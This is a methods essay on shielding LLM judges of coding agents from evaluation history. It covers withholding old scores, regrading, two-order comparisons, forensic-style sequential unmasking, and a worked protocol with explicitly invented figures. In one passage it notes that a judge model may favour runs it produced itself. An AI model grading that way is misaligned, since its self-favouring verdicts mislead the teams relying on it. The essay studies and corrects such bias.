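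The developer should edit only the changelog, the agent's report on its own work and any stored grades. The changelog can have no entry, the entry "revised", or a claim that a particular fault is fixed. The stored grade can be missing, low, high, or replaced with an irrelevant number, such as a build time. Test results in the agent's closing report should stay, because they are evidence about the present work. The developer should place each note where the real system would put it, because Brown and colleagues found that the same note had less effect in the middle of a record than in the judge's instructions.

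Traces of earlier versions can remain in less obvious places, such as commit messages, dates and file names like "report_v2_final". Comments in code can also affect the judge, as Moon and colleagues showed with the words "correct code". If a supposedly blind record still contains such traces, the test will underestimate the effect of history. After removing them, the developer should rerun the automatic tests to confirm that the program still behaves the same.

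Brown and colleagues' experiment is the closest model for such a test. They used both successful and failed runs with known outcomes, so they could count the verdicts that a note corrected as well as those it made wrong. Some verdicts would change on a second attempt even without a note, so the developer should also repeat the blind condition and subtract those changes. The runs should come from several models because a judge may favour its own work. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed fewer correct verdicts than Claude Opus 4.7 on two sets of tasks where Sonnet had also been the agent.

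The notes should include weak wording as well as strong. A remark by someone who admitted only skimming the run still overturned about one in ten correct verdicts, and real records probably contain more such remarks than confident expert verdicts.

A pass-or-fail verdict can also hide smaller effects. Brown and colleagues therefore had the judge mark each of seven or nine types of error as present or absent, and measured what share of the unmarked types it added because of a note. If a judge marks two of seven types without the note and four with it, the effect is two out of five, or 40%.

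Judges that use tools are expensive to run. Testing each of the seven notes and scores in the first table on 50 runs, with 10 calls per run, would require 3,500 separate investigations. Making only two calls per run reduces this to 700. Using 100 runs with one call each also requires 700, and gives more reliable results if the effect of history varies between tasks.

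## Procedures that limit the influence of history

The evidence is strongest for withholding history, because most experiments on prior scores, labels and notes included a condition without them. The difference between the conditions measures the distortion that withholding prevents. Good evidence also supports regrading the old version and comparing versions blind. Showing the history only after a first score is a well-developed idea, but few experiments have tested it directly, and warnings in the prompt have the weakest record.

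### Withholding history

A developer can withhold history by giving the judge a fresh context for every item and removing prior scores, attempt numbers and version names from the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues call leaving out such details "the direct safeguard" where the workflow allows it. Withholding ensures that the verdict on version 2 does not depend on what happened to version 1, but a blind judge can still overlook a bug or prefer long answers.

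The procedure also seems to work in revision loops. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ran a six-round loop in which the judge had no memory of earlier rounds. The loop's scores for 40 research proposals were no higher than scores from fresh calls. In Pan's loop, where GPT-3.5 was given the earlier rounds, its scores rose well above those of a blind judge. The two loops used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

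Deleting an old score costs nothing because it shortens the prompt. Grading each run in a fresh context costs more than grading runs in a batch, but the difference is small for agent runs, where the instructions make up little of each prompt. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each run takes 20,000, grading 25 runs in one prompt uses 20,080 input tokens per run, and grading them separately uses 22,000. If stored instructions cost a tenth of the normal price, grading separately costs the equivalent of 20,200 tokens per run. In a revision loop, fresh contexts are cheaper because the judge doesn't reread every old draft. Five rounds take 110,000 tokens in fresh contexts and 310,000 in one conversation, before any discount for stored text.

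Some history still reaches the judge because it is part of the code, such as the comment "fixed the off-by-one error" or a test named after an old bug. Forensic examiners have a similar problem when the biasing information is part of the evidence. For example, an autopsy reveals the dead person's race, but *Biased and Biasing* suggests that a pathologist who sees only the X-rays can judge whether the injuries fit a fall without knowing the person's race. Similarly, a developer can have one judge assess correctness from a copy of the code without comments, and another judge assess the comments. Comments don't affect the results of automated tests.

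Software should assemble the judge's prompt from a fixed list of permitted fields. The leaks in the system that Abdo and Brom examined show that instructing an agent to leave out the history is not enough.

### What the judge still needs

A judge without context will make worse decisions if the missing context is the task itself. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on answers to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required length or format. A judge reported faults, the model that wrote the answer revised it, and a program counted how many constraints the new answer met.

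The original answers met 84% of the constraints. Revised answers met 70% when the feedback came from a judge that had seen only the answers, 88% when the judge had also seen the instructions, and 87% when the model was told to revise without any feedback. In a follow-up with 300 answers, the judge saw the user's request with all the constraints removed, as if they were in a separate system prompt. Its feedback lowered the share of constraints met by 8 percentage points. The revised answers met 28 constraints that the originals had missed, but broke 66 that the originals had met. A plain request to revise raised the share by 6 points. This follow-up was exploratory, but two repeat runs gave nearly the same result.

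These judges did not have the task's requirements, so the results give no reason to show a judge its past verdicts. Another experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that extra material can make a judge less accurate even when the material is correct. A judge that checked news summaries against the original article wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When it also received a good reference summary, it wrongly flagged 70%, apparently because it treated differences from the reference as errors. An old version of a program might have the same effect, since most programming tasks have many good solutions. On questions with a single right answer, however, the reference helped.

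Withholding the history from the judge can also withhold requirements, because they often first appear there, for example in a user's complaint about version 1. A judge that isn't given the complaint may not detect that version 2 has resolved it. The developer can rewrite such entries as requirements and leave out the verdict on the earlier version.

| Entry in the history | What the judge receives |
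|---|---|
| "Version 1 scored 2.5" | Nothing |
| "Third attempt" | Nothing |
| "The user complained about American spelling" | "Use British spelling" |
| "Fixed: users were logged out when they reloaded the page" | "Users must stay logged in when they reload the page", with the test result |

The developer has to grade both versions against the same list of requirements. If they add one only when grading version 2, the two scores measure different things.

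### Regrading the old version

A blind score for version 2 is hard to compare with a score that version 1 received months earlier, because the judge may have changed in the meantime. Zhang and Yang measured this effect by having successive releases of three open models score the same research proposals with the same prompt.

The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. Switching from the old release to the new one replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. This was 12 to 35 percentage points more than when the same release scored the proposals twice.

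On code reviews, the newer Mistral still distinguished good from bad but was more lenient by 0.79 standard deviations. A team that graded version 1 of an agent with the old release and version 2 with the new one would see a large rise in scores even if the agent had not improved.

Converting old scores with a formula doesn't solve the problem. For Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items to decide whether to reject it, rescore the old work or adjust the old scores. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data. When they applied the test to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it correctly detected that the new judge was stricter but understated the shift, at 0.45 standard deviations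 compared with 0.73 on a larger set. With 200 tasks, regrading version 1 once also takes 200 calls, so the team may as well regrade it.

### Comparing versions in both orders

The judge can also see both versions together, labelled A and B, and choose the better one. The order matters because many judges favour a particular position. Temkit cites research in which swapping two answers changed their win rates by up to 75%.

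Suppose a judge correctly prefers version 2 on 40% of tasks and version 1 on 30%, and chooses whichever comes first on the remaining 30%. If version 1 always comes first, it wins 60% of the comparisons and looks better. If the judge compares each pair in both orders and a win counts only when the two verdicts agree, version 2 wins by 40% to 30%, with the other 30% undecided.

This procedure hides the history from the evaluating model and cancels any preference it has for either position. It doesn't measure how large the improvement is, so it can supplement separate scores but not replace them.

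### Score first, reveal later

Sometimes a judge has to see a list of known faults to check whether version 2 has repaired them. In that case, the developer can record the judge's blind score before revealing the list.

Forensic scientists developed this procedure for DNA evidence. A crime-scene sample may contain DNA from several people, or very little DNA, which leaves room for interpretation. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) warned that analysts who already know the suspect's DNA profile may interpret the sample to fit it. They proposed that the analyst first interpret the sample and write down which genetic variants would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim, and updates the record before seeing the suspect's profile. A separate case manager handles the other case information.

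*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror and colleagues, 2015) proposed linear sequential unmasking, a version for forensic decisions more generally. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners using a later extension also order the remaining information, starting with what is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. An evaluator of a coding agent might read the code and test results first, then the list of old faults, and the old scores last or not at all.

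There is less evidence that sequential unmasking improves decisions than that irrelevant information distorts them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their past judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. However, Brent Ostrum, commenting on the work of Krane and colleagues, pointed out that the two studies with qualified fingerprint examiners had only five and six participants. Another commentator, Jeffrey Wells, objected that without knowing how common the bias was in DNA analysis, nobody could tell whether the new procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that more research was needed, but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune.

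Some forensic scientists argue that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes how William Thompson replied with a model in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. In this model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

*Biased and Biasing* adds that such information may be counted twice. If a DNA analyst knows what an eyewitness said, the court hears the eyewitness's account once directly and again through the analyst's conclusion. A blind score avoids this double counting, and a team that believes the old score is informative can still combine the two afterwards, weighting each by its precision.

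Stelmakh and colleagues describe a similar procedure in peer review. The AISTATS 2017 conference obtained reviews from some earlier conferences and showed them to senior committee members only after initial reviewing was complete.

Direct tests with LLM judges are lacking, and a second verdict isn't necessarily better than the first. When Dutta and Moharir challenged their judges' verdicts, most of the reversals made the result worse. The blind score should therefore stay on record, and a changed score should count only if the judge cites a line of code or a test result that justifies the change.

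A second judge used to confirm a score should not see the first score. *Biased and Biasing* reports that in April 2024 an Oregon court excluded a firearms examiner's confirmation of another examiner's conclusions because the confirming examiner already knew them.

### Batches and warnings

A team that can't grade each item in a fresh context can at least alternate items that are likely to pass with items that are likely to fail. Temkit recommends this based on a test in which three models graded 21 items in one conversation. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes this rise to the models' own earlier verdicts, but a perfect judge would produce much the same pattern because the bad items came last.

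Verdicts in the sorted order did not differ significantly from verdicts in fresh contexts (d = −0.07), but verdicts in the mixed order clearly did (d = −0.46). The test therefore doesn't show that mixing reduces bias overall. Mixing is still useful for comparing two versions of an agent, because it spreads any shift over both. The two versions' attempts at the same task should go into different batches, so that the judge cannot grade one against the other.

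Temkit also suggests reserving fresh contexts for the items on which the judge is least certain. A team could grade everything in batches, then regrade each item near the pass mark in its own fresh context. It should regrade items just above the mark as well as those just below it, because regrading only the failures would raise the pass rate by luck alone.

Warnings are a poor substitute for removing the history. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests, a warning worked on some data but left a penalty on other data. The warning also added 6% to the tokens per call, and step-by-step analysis added 18%. Telling the judge to imitate a certain personality is no more reliable, because the personality that helped most differed between the models Chen and colleagues tested.

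Ste-Marie's warning to sports judges also had no clear effect. Keeping gymnastics judges away from training sessions would be closer to withholding history. Kramer's idea of drawing a new order for each round of a diving final would only spread an order effect over more pairs of divers.

### A protocol for two versions of a coding agent

Suppose a team wants to know whether version 2 of its coding agent is better than version 1. Each version has attempted the same 200 tasks once, and the team has saved all 400 runs. Automatic tests check whether the code works. An LLM judge scores each change from 0 to 5 on how well it meets the request and follows the project's rules, and the pass mark is 4.

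The team removes comments, commit messages, dates, version names and the agent's closing messages from the judge's copies, then reruns the tests. Every call to the judge uses the same model and a fresh context.

| Step | What the judge sees | What it returns | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blind score | Task, project rules, one code change, test results | A score, and any faults with line numbers | 400 |
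| 2. Noise check | The same material again for 50 of the runs | A new score | 50 |
| 3. Blind comparison | Task, rules, both changes as A and B, with their test results, in each order | The better change, or a tie | 400 |
| 4. Repair check | Version 2's change and test results, and the faults found in version 1 | Whether each fault remains, with evidence, and a new score if needed | 200 |
| 5. Control for the repair check | Version 1's change and test results, with its own confirmed faults | The same as in step 4 | 20 |

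The team mixes the runs of both versions in random order for steps 1 and 2, and saves the results of the first three steps before the repair check begins. It asks for line numbers because requiring a citation for each fault reduced false alarms in one experiment by Kumar and colleagues. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the number of real errors found barely dropped.

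In step 5, the judge receives version 1's unrepaired code as if it were the new version. A person has already confirmed the faults, so the judge should report that all of them remain. If it calls 6 of the 52 faults repaired, it wrongly reports a repair for about 12% of unrepaired faults.

The results might look like these invented figures.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
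|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass the automatic tests | 118 | 131 | +6.5 points (−1.2 to 14.2) |
| Average blind score | 3.40 | 3.70 | +0.30 (0.13 to 0.47) |
| Runs scoring at least 4 | 92 | 110 | +9.0 points (0.4 to 17.6) |
| Preferred in both orders | 56 | 84 | 60 tasks undecided |
| Average score after the repair check | not rescored | 3.76 | not compared |

The main result is the blind gain of 0.30 points. The team treats each task as one pair when it calculates the intervals. It separately reports version 2's average of 3.76 after the judge saw the old faults, the number of scores that rose or fell, and the evidence for each change. It doesn't subtract version 1's 3.40 from 3.76, because the judge reviewed only version 2 a second time.

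The team should also list the tasks that only version 1 passed. If the judge passed only version 2 on 48 tasks and only version 1 on 30, the net gain is 18, but the agent may have got worse at 30 tasks. Some of these apparent regressions will be grading errors. If 8 of the 50 repeated gradings in step 2 change between pass and fail, grading the same 200 runs twice would produce about 32 disagreements. A person should inspect the 30 tasks before anyone concludes that the agent has got worse at them, and the team may need to run both versions on them again.

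Under the full protocol, the judge reads code changes 1,470 times, including 800 times for the comparisons. A team with less money can show each pair once in a random order, which saves 400 readings and still balances the positions on average. However, the team then cannot tell whether the judge's choice on a particular task reflects a real preference or a habit of choosing the first answer.
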